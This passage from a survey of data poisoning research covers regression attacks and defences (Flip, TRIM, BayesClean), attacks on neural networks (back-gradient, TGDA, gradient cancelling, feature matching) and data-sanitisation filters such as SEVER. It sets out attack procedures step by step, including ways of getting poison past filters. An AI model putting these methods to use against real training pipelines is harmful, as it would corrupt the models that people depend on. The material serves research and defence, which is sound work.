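They summarise the LASSO result as an average dose change of 93.49% for 75% of patients. Their table of quantiles implies that 93.49% was the smallest change among those patients, so the average would be higher. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. At a poison rate of 8%, half of the patients still had their doses changed by 75%.

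One contributor is unlikely to supply 20% of such a dataset. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, point out that 59 contributors built the warfarin dataset, an average of 1.7% each. They therefore tested a poison rate of 2%, with an attacker who knows nothing about the model and has only a smaller set of similar data.

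The Flip attack selects records whose responses are close to one end of the permitted range, copies their features and moves the responses to the other end. It resembles furthest-first label flipping in that it selects the records it can make most wrong. Across seven models, the median of the mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.07. The number of patients whose recommended dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by about a fifth.

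The error of one model, Huber regression, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Huber regression penalises large residuals in proportion to their size instead of their square, so an extreme response has less effect on the fit. On 26 datasets, 4% poison from Flip doubled the MSE of most models, but Huber regression and an SVM adapted to regression were more resistant.

Müller and colleagues also found that StatP hardly affects flexible models. At 10% poison, a neural network's MSE rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. StatP puts its records in corners of the feature space where real data seldom occur, and a network can fit those records without changing its predictions elsewhere. Flip gives realistic features the wrong response, so the network can't fit both the clean and the poisoned records.

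### TRIM, a defence based on small residuals

To counter their own attacks, Jagielski and colleagues proposed TRIM, which tries to train on as many records as there are honest ones. Suppose that n records are honest, p are poisoned, and the developer knows p:

1. Choose n of the n + p records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residuals of all the records and keep the n smallest.
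3. Refit the model to those n records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

In the example with one planted record, fitting all six records gives a slope of 0.6875. The planted record then has a residual of 0.6875, while the largest residual among the other five is 0.3125, so TRIM discards the planted record and the next fit restores the slope to 1. TRIM starts from five random records rather than all six, but in this example it reaches the same result whichever five it picks.

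The loss never rises from one round to the next, and the number of subsets is finite, so TRIM always stops. In the experiments it took a few dozen rounds at most, and about 0.02 seconds on the housing data.

A bound on the damage follows from a short argument. The n honest records are one of the subsets TRIM could choose, so the best possible subset has a loss no higher than the clean model's loss on honest data. At most p of the chosen records are poisoned, so at least n − p are honest. Spreading the whole loss over just those records gives

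MSE on those honest records ≤ (clean model's loss) / (1 − p/n)

With 20 poisoned records for every 100 honest ones, the MSE is at most 1.25 times the clean model's loss. The bound leaves out up to p honest records, which the model may predict badly. The bound also applies only to the best subset, and TRIM may stop at a worse one.

TRIM did better than the bound in practice. Against the optimised attacks, its MSE for ridge and LASSO was within 1% of the clean model's, except for LASSO on house prices, where it was 6% lower. Huber regression did badly, and on house prices its MSE was more than three times that of the undefended ridge model. However, the attacker had designed the poison to harm an undefended model, not to evade TRIM.

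### What TRIM needs to know

In practice, a developer doesn't know how many records are poisoned. Müller and colleagues poisoned the warfarin, loan and housing datasets at a rate of 4% and ran TRIM with guessed rates from 0% to 10%. The test error was lowest when the guess was right. Guesses that were too low left poisoned records in the data, and guesses that were too high removed clean records that the model needed. The 1% result therefore describes how well TRIM works when it is given the correct rate.

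Their alternative, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses at the amount of poison and records the training loss each time. The loss falls steeply while poison remains, then almost levels off once only honest records are left to remove. iTrim uses the first guess at which the loss hardly falls. With 2% poison in the warfarin data, it reduced the median error to 8.51, compared with 8.49 without an attack. The method relies on the poison having far larger residuals than the honest data, which is true of the poison Flip produces but might not be true of a more careful attacker's.

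TRIM can also fail when it discards the right number of records. Suppose the attacker in the example plants two records at (1, 0), a poison rate of 29%, and TRIM is correctly set to discard two of the seven. If its starting subset includes both planted records and omits the honest ones at 0.8 and 1, the first fit has a slope of 0.22. The planted records then have residuals of 0.22, while the two omitted honest records have residuals of 0.63 and 0.78, so TRIM keeps the same five records and stops. A third of the possible starting subsets lead to this outcome. The MSE on the honest records is then 0.27, compared with 0.10 if the developer had used no defence. Several random starts would solve this small example, because the correct subset has a loss of zero, but real data are noisy and the correct subset may not stand out so clearly.

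### Categorical features and exact solutions

Many regression datasets include categories, such as the district a house is in. Developers usually give each category its own column, which holds 1 if the record belongs to that category and 0 otherwise. Earlier attacks treated these columns as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards, which can weaken the poison. Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) made the choice of category part of the optimisation in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*. They kept the responses fixed and achieved a higher MSE than the previous benchmark on every dataset they tested.

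Guedes-Ayala and colleagues also looked for the best possible attack instead of a local maximum. They merged the two levels into one problem by replacing the developer's training with its KKT conditions. These equations multiply the poison's features by the model's weights, and such products are hard to handle in a solver unless the weights have known limits. Guedes-Ayala's team derived limits from how far a given number of planted records can shift a ridge model. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala's team could still solve only toy examples exactly and used a heuristic for the rest.

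Costa and colleagues applied a similar approach to logistic regression classifiers. Their reformulation gave much tighter upper limits on the damage within a fixed computing time, but proving that an attack is the worst possible remained difficult.

### Poison that resembles honest data

The attacks of 2018 produced large residuals, which is what TRIM looks for. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker a second aim, to avoid detection. The attacker maximises

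a × (validation MSE) − (1 − a) × R

where R measures the risk of detection and a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. To calculate R, the attacker takes the clean regression line and makes two copies, one shifted up and one shifted down by the typical size of an honest residual. R is the product of the poison's losses on the two copies, so it is small when the poison lies close to either of them. Such poison is about as far from the clean line as an ordinary honest record. The attacker also rescales the two terms, because otherwise the larger one dominates and the poison jumps abruptly from obvious outliers to harmless points.

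They tested linear regression on four datasets (loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use) and neural networks on the first two. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Stealthier poison did less damage to undefended models. But when the attacker gave most weight to stealth (a = 0.1), most of the defences, including TRIM, made the linear models less accurate than they were with no defence. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only while the poison rate was below about 15%.

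In a synthetic test, TRIM failed at poison rates above about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that, as in the example with two planted records, the poison pulls the line so far that clean records have larger residuals than poisoned ones.

Such rates are high for a dataset with many independent contributors, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues are considering industrial sensors. A plant may buy all its sensors from one or two suppliers, so an attacker who can break into one can break into many with little extra effort. The attacker can then make small changes to many readings instead of large changes to a few.

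Their own defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate of the poison rate. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of plausible values around each prediction, and discards records outside a fixed multiple of that range. Poison that conflicts with the clean data increases the model's uncertainty and widens the range, so BayesClean may keep some clean records that TRIM would remove. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences at low poison rates and better than most of them above 20–30%. Neural networks were harder to protect, and defences often left them less accurate than before. Since the attacker didn't know which defence the developer used, these tests don't show how well BayesClean would work against poison designed to stay inside its range.

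## Poisoning neural networks with a small share of the data, from 2017

The gradient attacks on SVMs and regression models calculate how the trained parameters change when a poison point moves slightly. The calculation assumes that the developer has trained the model to its exact optimum and uses the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives. Both the assumption and the use of H cause problems for neural networks.

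### Why the earlier formula fails

The training loss of a ridge regression has a single minimum, so every good training method finds the same model. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and the random starting parameters and even the order of the examples affect which one training reaches. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker who chose which MNIST images came first in training reduced test accuracy modestly without changing any image or label, though the model still learned.

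Developers also tend to stop training a network before its loss reaches a minimum. The earlier formula describes how a minimum moves, so it can give a wrong gradient for a network that is not near one.

The size of the Hessian is the other obstacle. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) attacked a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The network had more than 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 200 billion entries and would take roughly 800 gigabytes to store. The attacker can solve a linear system instead of inverting this matrix, but must still train the network precisely before each move of the poison point.

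Koh and Liang had avoided this problem earlier in 2017 by keeping every layer except the last fixed. This left an ordinary logistic classifier, which they poisoned with the convex method. Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted an attack that accounts for changes in all the layers.

### Back-gradient optimisation

Their method works with a short training run instead of a finished model. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

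w_new = w − η ∇_wℒ(w, x_c)

where ℒ is the training objective, x_c the poison point and η a fixed step size. After T steps, the parameters depend on x_c through every step taken. The attacker can trace that dependence backwards:

1. Train for T steps on the clean data and the poison point.
2. Compute u, the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters. Set G, the gradient for the poison point, to zero.
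3. Undo the last training step to recover the parameters before it.
4. Add the poison point's influence on that step: G ← G − η (∇_x∇_wℒ)ᵀ u.
5. Carry u back across the step: u ← u − η H u. It now measures how the final validation loss responds to the earlier parameters.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the start of the run.
7. Move the poison point a small distance in the direction of G and return to step 1.

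The attacker needs only the product of the Hessian and u, and can estimate it from two gradients, one at w and one a tiny distance from w in the direction of u.

In an invented example with one parameter, the model is f(x) = wx, the honest record is (1, 1) and the poison is (0.5, 0). Training minimises half the sum of the squared errors, starting from w = 0 with η = 0.5. Three steps take w to 0.5, 0.69 and 0.76. The attacker wants to raise the loss on the honest record by changing the poison's feature. Working backwards, the last step contributes 0.083 to the gradient of that loss with respect to the feature, and the middle step contributes 0.023. The first step contributes nothing, because at w = 0 the prediction is zero whatever the poison's feature is. The total of 0.106 is positive, so the attacker should increase the feature. Full training would take w to 0.8 and give a gradient of 0.128,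 which is also positive, so three steps are enough to find the right direction.

Undoing the steps saves memory because the attacker doesn't have to store a copy of all the parameters for each one. For plain gradient descent, the published algorithm undoes the steps only approximately. Each step used the gradient at the parameters before it, which the attacker hasn't recovered yet, so the algorithm uses the gradient at the parameters after it instead. The two gradients are close if the steps are small.

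### Spam, malware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked three classifiers: logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier that minimises squared error) and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They used two datasets. Spambase has 4,601 emails, each described by which of 54 words it contains. The other dataset describes the behaviour of 530 ransomware programs, which encrypt a victim's files for ransom, and 549 harmless programs.

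Each training set had only 100 examples, and the attacker added up to 20 more. With about 15% poison in the Spambase data, the two linear classifiers' error rose to as much as 30%, and the small network's to 25%. On the ransomware data, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

Muñoz-González and colleagues then trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 MNIST images to recognise all ten digits. Adding 60 poisoned images, a rate of 5.7%, almost doubled its error and did much more harm than random label flips. In a separate test, which they call a targeted availability attack, the attacker tried to make the model classify 8s as 3s. A poison rate of just under 4% raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%, with little effect on other digits.

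The test on the CNN was much smaller, using only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and ten poisoned ones (1%). Over five random splits of the data, the error rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The same amount of poison raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%.

Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that a small share of poisoned data can significantly compromise neural networks. Their evidence is a ten-neuron network trained on 100 examples. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls their attack on neural networks ineffective because accuracy fell by less than 1%. That is fair for the CNN result but not for the spam result.

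A later test on the full MNIST dataset supports the more cautious reading. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that back-gradient poisoning at a rate of 2.9% reduced a CNN's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points. Computing the poison took 2,153 hours, about three months, because the attack optimises one point at a time.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu ran that test in 2022 to compare the method with their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker leads by choosing the poison and the developer follows by training on it.

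TGDA uses the gradient formula from the convex attacks but applies it at the network's current parameters, without waiting for training to finish. The attacker again solves a linear system instead of inverting H. The gradient is only approximate while the network is still changing, so the attack alternates between one attacker step to raise the validation loss and 20 steps of training the network on the clean and poisoned data.

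The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn a clean image and its label into a poisoned image, rather than adjusting each image separately. Before the attack, he trains the generator to reproduce its input, so that the poison starts out looking like real data. Each later step changes the generator's parameters and therefore all the poison at once, so a larger amount of poison takes no longer to compute. Lu, Kamath and Yu class this as a clean-label attack because each image keeps its original label.

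To measure the damage, the researchers trained a new network from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. At a poison rate of 2.9%, a CNN's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, a smaller CNN fell from 69.4% to 65.2%, and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts between layers, fell from 95.0% to 89.4%. The loss in percentage points exceeded the poison rate on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. TGDA was far faster than back-gradient optimisation, taking 75 hours for the MNIST CNN, although ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors.

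The attack had to anticipate the developer's training to work. When the network didn't retrain during the attack, the poison lowered the accuracy of the two simpler MNIST models by at most 0.05 points. A simpler objective, in which the attacker maximises the loss on the poisoned training set, also failed against networks and slightly raised the CNN's accuracy. A network can have a high loss on the poison and still classify clean images correctly.

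### Poison made for another model

An attacker who doesn't know the developer's model has to compute the poison on a surrogate model, and the poison may not transfer. In the 2017 spam and malware tests, poison made for one linear classifier harmed the other about as much. It harmed the small neural network less, but still noticeably. Poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. On MNIST, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on the CNN, and poison made for the CNN harmed logistic regression no more than random label flips did.

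Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, name two main factors in whether poison transfers: how vulnerable the target model is, and how complex the surrogate is. A short calculation shows how both can matter. If the attacker moves a poison point a small distance d in the direction that is worst for the surrogate, the target's validation loss rises by about

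d × ‖target's gradient‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A vulnerable target has a large gradient, so the same move does more damage. A surrogate helps if its gradient points roughly the same way as the target's. A very flexible surrogate may instead have a gradient that depends on its own peculiarities, such as the random parameters it started from.

Lu, Kamath and Yu's tests on MNIST partly contradict the results of 2017. These are the accuracy losses in percentage points at a poison rate of 2.9%, with the surrogate in the left-hand column:

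| Poison made for | Logistic regression | Fully connected network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Fully connected network | 0.13 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| CNN | 3.22 | 1.47 | 1.11 |

The CNN was the best surrogate overall, and poison made with it harmed logistic regression more than poison made for logistic regression. In the 2017 study, poison made with a CNN had hardly transferred. The two studies used different attacks, amounts of poison and training sets, so comparing them doesn't show whether complex surrogates are better.

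### Gradient cancelling

TGDA's modest results could mean that the attack was weak or that networks are hard to poison. To separate the two explanations, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered an attacker who could overwrite the network's parameters directly. A method called gradient-based parameter corruption changes the parameters by a limited amount in a direction that raises the loss. A relative change of 50% to a CNN's parameters cut its MNIST accuracy by 24.8 points, whereas TGDA had changed them by 74% and cut accuracy by only 1.1 points. Much less accurate models therefore existed within the distance that TGDA had moved the parameters, although poisoned data might not be able to produce them.

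Gradient cancelling takes such a corrupted model as its target, like the model-targeted attacks on SVMs. Training can come to rest at parameters w only if the gradient of the loss there is zero. The attacker therefore looks for poison that cancels the gradient from the clean data:

g_clean(w) + ε g_poison(w) = 0

Each g is an average gradient at w, and ε is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The attacker starts with copies of randomly chosen clean images and computes g_clean once. He then adjusts the pixels, but not the labels, to make the sum as small as possible. Since w stays fixed, he doesn't have to train the network while adjusting them, and the two-level problem becomes an ordinary minimisation.

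A zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a network trained from scratch will reach w, because training may stop at another low point. Lu and colleagues therefore retrained each model on the mixed data, and the networks were more vulnerable than the TGDA results had suggested. At a poison rate of 2.9%, gradient cancelling lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 for TGDA. On TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, it lowered the deeper ResNet-34's accuracy by 13.2 points, compared with 4.4 for TGDA.

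Some of this damage depends on pixel values outside the range of real images. The main MNIST experiments allowed such values, but an ordinary image file can't store them. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the permitted range, the CNN's accuracy loss at a 2.9% poison rate fell from 9.6 points to 5.9, and a fully connected network's fell from 6.1 to 3.3. The clipped poison still reduced accuracy several times as much as TGDA did.

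### How much poison a target requires

The cancelling condition also sets a minimum amount of poison for each target. For logistic regression with two classes, taking the dot product of the condition with w turns it into an equation between single numbers. A poison example contributes −t / (1 + eᵗ) to this equation, where t = y f(x) is positive if the target model classifies the example as labelled. The contribution can't be lower than about −0.278, which it reaches at t = 1.28. Cancelling the clean gradient therefore requires

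ε ≥ w · g_clean(w) / 0.278

The numerator is positive when the clean data push the weights towards zero, as they do if the target model gives high probability to wrong labels, and the poison then has to push the weights the other way. An example on the target model's decision boundary gives no such push, and one far on the correct side gives almost none because its loss is already close to zero. No example can exceed the limit, however extreme its features. If the numerator is 0.139, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones, a poison rate of 33%.

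Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a point's squared error can influence the fit without limit. If features and responses can take any value, even a tiny amount of poison can produce any chosen regression line. The house price and warfarin experiments prevented this by limiting features and responses.

For networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and with more than two classes the proven minimum is lower. Lu and colleagues still quote the two-class threshold for their ten-class tasks because it predicts the outcome better. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, that threshold is 1.29 poisoned images per clean one, a rate of 56%. The proven minimum is about a quarter of that ratio, a rate of roughly 24%. The distinction matters because, in one of their own tests, TGDA had produced a logistic regression model from equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, although the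 two-class threshold for that model was a ratio of 2.33.

Poison below the threshold still reduces accuracy. Overwriting ResNet-18's parameters lowered its accuracy by 21.7 points, and gradient cancelling caused almost two thirds of that loss with 2.9% poison. The loss grew with the amount of poison, reaching 20.0 points at the threshold.

The threshold also applies to one exact set of parameters, and another set that makes the same mistakes may be reachable with less poisoned data. Halving all the parameters of a logistic regression model leaves its predicted labels unchanged but lowers its confidence in them. For the MNIST target, this lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. Accuracy then fell by 44 points at a 2.9% poison rate, compared with 23 points for the original target.

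### Pre-trained feature extractors

Many developers now download a feature extractor and train only a linear classifier, or head, on top of it, instead of training a whole network on their own labelled data. A feature extractor is a network that someone else has trained to turn images into useful features. Contrastive learning can produce one without labels, by training it to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images.

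*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* assumes that the extractor is trustworthy and the attacker can only add labelled images to the head's training set. (Attacks on pre-training usually assume much more access. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022), the attacker alters all the training images by default.) The study uses CIFAR-10 with two extractors: a ResNet-18 pre-trained on the same images without labels, and a larger ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Without poisoning, accuracy is 89.7% with the ResNet-18 and 93.0% with the ResNet-50.

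Training only a linear head makes the training problem convex again, which should help the attacker. If the attacker could insert poisoned features directly, a poison rate of 2.9% would lower accuracy by 36.6 points with the first extractor and 43.0 with the second. But the attacker has to supply images, and the extractor limits which features an image can produce.

With no restriction on the images, gradient cancelling did nearly as much damage, lowering accuracy by 29.5 and 39.4 points. But the poisoned images looked like noise, and in the first case their pixel values were about 100 times too large. When the attacker clipped the values and kept each image close to a real one, accuracy fell by only 2.5 and 4.4 points.

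An attack called feature matching recovers much of the lost ground by splitting the task into stages:

1. Corrupt the head's parameters directly to obtain a bad target.
2. Use gradient cancelling to find poisoned features that lead training to that target.
3. For each poisoned feature vector, find the clean image whose features are nearest, and keep that image's label.
4. Adjust the image to bring its features closer to the poisoned ones, with a penalty β on changes to the pixels.

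With β = 0.25, this lowered accuracy by 6.3 points with the first extractor and 21.5 with the second. A weaker penalty of 0.1 increased the drops in accuracy to 12.4 and 33.5 points but changed the images more. About 10% of the poisoned images made for the ImageNet extractor had abnormally large pixel values, so a simple range check might catch some of them.

### Comparing the attacks

The table gives the accuracy lost in percentage points, with every ratio of poisoned to clean data converted to a poison rate.

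| Attack | Model and data | Poison rate | Accuracy lost | Limits on comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient | CNN, three MNIST digits | 1.0% | Not significant | 1,000 training images |
| Back-gradient | CNN, MNIST | 2.9% | 0.1 | Later test on the full dataset |
| TGDA | CNN, MNIST | 2.9% | 1.1 | |
| TGDA | CNN, MNIST | 50% | 4.8 | |
| Gradient cancelling | CNN, MNIST | 2.9% | 5.9 | Clipped; 9.6 without clipping |
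| Gradient cancelling | CNN, MNIST | 50% | 13.3 | Clipped; 23.8 without clipping |
| TGDA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 5.5 | |
| TGDA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 17.2 | |
| Gradient cancelling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 13.7 | Probably unclipped |
| Gradient cancelling | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 18.3 | Probably unclipped |
| Gradient cancelling | ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 2.9% | 13.2 | Probably unclipped |
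| Feature matching | Linear head, CIFAR-10 extractor | 2.9% | 6.3–12.4 | Only the head trains |
| Feature matching | Linear head, ImageNet extractor | 2.9% | 21.5–33.5 | Only the head trains; some abnormal images |

The damage grows much more slowly than the amount of poison. Gradient cancelling lowers ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points when 2.9% of the data is poisoned, almost quadrupling its error rate, but by only another 4.6 points when half of the data is poisoned. At 2.9% poison, several attacks raise the error rate by far more than 2.9 points, while at 50% no attack in the table raises it by more than 50 points.

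The attackers in all these tests knew the clean training data and the model's architecture, which Lu and colleagues caution may not be realistic. In the transfer tests, poison usually did less harm when it was made for a different kind of model from the one attacked.

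## Filtering poisoned data and training models that withstand it, from 2017

Most of the attackers described so far faced a developer who trained on every example received. A developer can instead sanitise the data, by removing or relabelling suspicious examples before training, or use a training method that limits how much any small group of examples can change the model. TRIM, the regression defence that repeatedly discards the records with the largest residuals, combines elements of both approaches.

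### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Label flips often do most damage far from the boundary, where nearly all of a flipped example's honest neighbours have the opposite label. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu use those neighbours to undo the flips:

1. For each training example, find the k nearest other examples.
2. Calculate the share of them that have the most common label.
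3. If that share is at least η, give the example that label.

The main tests used an η of 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half of the neighbours, so every example took its neighbours' majority label. A higher η changes fewer labels, which leaves more poison in place during an attack but reduces accuracy slightly less when there is no attack.

They tested the method on a linear classifier with 100 training examples. The attacker tried every possible flip, retrained the model each time, kept the most harmful flip and repeated the search. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rose to 2.8 times its clean level on breast cancer data, 6.0 times on MNIST 1s and 7s, and 4.5 times on Spambase. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the breast cancer and spam data and very slightly higher on MNIST. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier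 a little worse, because it also changes unpoisoned labels where the classes overlap.

These results depend on trusted data, because Paudice and his co-authors chose k with 100 validation examples that the attacker couldn't touch, as many as were in the training set. A developer who had that much clean data could train on it instead. The method also relies on flipped examples being isolated. If an attacker flips most of the labels in one neighbourhood, relabelling changes the correct labels there to match the flipped ones. The researchers left such coordinated flips to future work.

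### Distance from the class centres

An attacker who adds examples can place them anywhere, so a common defence is to discard examples that lie too far from the rest of their class. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studied two such filters. Both measure how far an example is from the centre of its class, which is the average of all examples with that label. The sphere filter removes examples beyond a set distance. The slab filter measures distance only along the line through the two classes' centres.

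In an invented example with two features, the centre of spam is at (1, 0) and the centre of legitimate mail is at (−1, 0). The sphere filter keeps emails within 2 of the centre of their labelled class, and the slab filter keeps those within 1 of it, measured along the line between the two centres. A planted email labelled spam at (−1, 0) passes the sphere filter, but the slab filter removes it because it is 2 away from the spam centre along the line. One at (0, 1.7) passes both filters, since most of its distance from the spam centre is at right angles to the line. An attacker has only one such direction to exploit here, but would have thousands in data with thousands of features.

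### A limit on the damage past a filter

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt and his co-authors therefore calculated a limit on the damage from any attack that passes the filter and adds at most ε poisoned examples for each clean one. Their argument generalises the explanation of why some datasets resist poisoning.

Let F be the set of examples that the filter lets through, n the number of clean examples and L the total loss. For any model θ, define

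U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; clean data) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

The first term is θ's average loss on the clean data, and the second is the most that poison can add to it. As in the earlier argument, the trained model's total loss on the mixed data can't exceed θ's. Because losses are never negative, the trained model's average loss on the clean part can't exceed U(θ). Every θ therefore gives a valid limit, and the θ with the lowest U gives the tightest one.

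The search for it repeats three steps:

1. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Calculate U for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far.
3. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that example.

The examples found in step 1 also form an attack. If the loss is convex and the dataset is large, this attack raises the total training loss close to the limit, so the limit is not far above the highest loss an attack can cause.

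The limit is approximate because it assumes that loss on the clean training data is close to loss on new data, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that matter to the model. It doesn't hold for neural networks, whose loss isn't convex. The calculation also needs the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters on a known dataset but not to certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

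### Images, text and poisoned centres

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave both filters the true centres, calculated from clean data. This is a stronger defence than any real developer has. They then calculated the centres from the mixed data, as a developer would have to do. The table gives the error of an SVM on test data:

| Dataset | Poison rate | No attack | Filters with true centres | Filters with poisoned centres |
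|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 23% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 23% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| IMDB | 2.9% | 12% | 23% | – |

When the filter used the true class centres, the two image datasets were hard to poison. The calculated upper limits on error were 7% for MNIST 1–7 and 10% for Dogfish, even though the attacker could use pixel values that no real image has. Simple label flips did little damage, and gradient ascent got stuck at poor local maxima.

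IMDB is a set of 25,000 film reviews, labelled by whether the reviewer liked the film and described by which of 89,527 words they contain. Only 2.9% poison nearly doubled the classifier's error, to 23%. Most of the words reveal little about the reviewer's opinion, but they account for much of the distance between an honest review and the centre of its class. An attacker can therefore replace neutral words with misleading ones and keep the planted review as close to the centre as an honest one. The attack used a rough method for turning computed features into whole words, so 23% may not be the worst possible error.

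The last column shows what happened when the attacker could move the centres. Suppose the two classes are equally large and the attacker gives all his examples the same label. At a poison rate of 23%, they make up 37.5% of that class, so its centre moves more than a third of the way towards them. The line between the centres also turns, and the slab turns with it, so the filter starts to accept examples far on the wrong side. At a poison rate of 2.9%, the planted examples make up only 5.7% of the class and the centre hardly moves. On MNIST 1–7, the average loss stayed at or below 0.12 for poison rates up to about 5%.

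### Attacks that pass common filters

A year later Koh and colleagues, who are the same three researchers, showed that an attacker can get past many filters without moving the centres much. They considered five filters, all fitted to the mixed data:

| Filter | What it removes | Why the poison passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Examples far from the centre of their class | The attacker keeps within the allowed distance |
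| Slab | Examples far from that centre along the line between the two centres | The attacker keeps within the allowed distance |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples with no close neighbours | Planted examples are close neighbours of one another |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Examples that don't fit the main directions of variation | A large group of similar examples creates its own direction |
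| Training loss | Examples that a model trained on the mixed data fits badly | The model learns to fit the group |

The attacker solves the usual bilevel problem with the filter's limits as extra constraints. An exact solution would take too long, so Koh and colleagues built three attacks that approximate it. The influence attack follows the gradient of the test loss, as the 2012 attack on SVMs did, and moves the poison back within the filter's limits whenever it crosses them. The min-max attack collects the permitted examples with the highest loss, as in the 2017 algorithm. The KKT attack starts with a bad model and searches for poison that would make training produce it.

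With a poison rate of 2.9%, the min-max attack raised the error on the Enron spam data from 2.9% to 23.7%, and on IMDB from 11.9% to 29.2%. About 30% of the Enron training emails are spam. If the test emails have the same proportion, delivering every email would give an error rate of about 30%, so the poisoned model is only slightly better than no filter. Earlier attacks designed without regard to sanitisation failed against the same defences.

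An attacker can defeat the last three filters in the table by grouping the poisoned emails. The Enron training set has 4,137 emails, so the attacker adds about 124. If these are 62 copies of each of two emails, every copy has 61 neighbours at a distance of zero, and a filter that looks for isolated examples ranks the poison as the most normal mail in the set. Fitting 62 identical emails also reduces the SVM's total training loss a lot, so their loss may end up lower than that of honest emails. A filter based on training loss then removes honest mail and increases the poison rate. The attacker can vary the copies slightly, because exact copies would be easy to find and delete.

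The sphere and slab filters fail instead because their limits leave enough room for harmful text. At this poison rate their centres hardly move, so using the true centres would make little difference.

Sanitisation still reduces the damage somewhat. In a test on Enron at the same poison rate, *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* found that a filter reduced the error the attack added from 31.9 percentage points to 25.6. The filter cut the range of scores available to the attacker, relative to the gap between the classes, by about nine tenths. It also slightly raised the error without an attack, to 3.2%.

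### SEVER and the direction of gradients

To damage a model, poisoned examples have to pull its parameters somewhere together. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, designed a defence that looks for this shared pull:

1. Train the model on all the data.
2. For each example, calculate the gradient of its loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction along which these gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of gradients.
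4. Give each example a score equal to the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and repeat from step 1.

The direction of the gradients matters more than their length, as an invented example shows. A model has 100 parameters, and the honest gradients vary by about 1 in every direction, so a typical one has a length of about 10. The poisoned examples make up 5% of the training data, and their gradients all have a length of 5 and point the same way. A filter that removes the longest gradients would keep all the poison. But the poison more than doubles the variance in its own direction, so SEVER finds that direction. Each poisoned example scores 25 along it, while a typical honest one scores about 1.

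Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version of SEVER that removes examples partly at random. If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction and a share ε of the examples is corrupted, SEVER stops at parameters where the gradient of the true loss is at most of the order σ√ε, plus any error from imperfect training. The guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of parameters, d, grows, whereas simple outlier removal tolerates a share of poison of only about 1/√d. For convex losses, the guarantee also limits how far the final loss can exceed the best possible loss.

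The defence SEVER was tested on the Enron data against many settings of the attack algorithm of Koh and colleagues. At a poison rate of 1%, the worst attack raised the error of an SVM protected by SEVER from 3% to 7.3%. The worst errors for the other defences, which included removing examples by distance, loss or gradient length, ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%.

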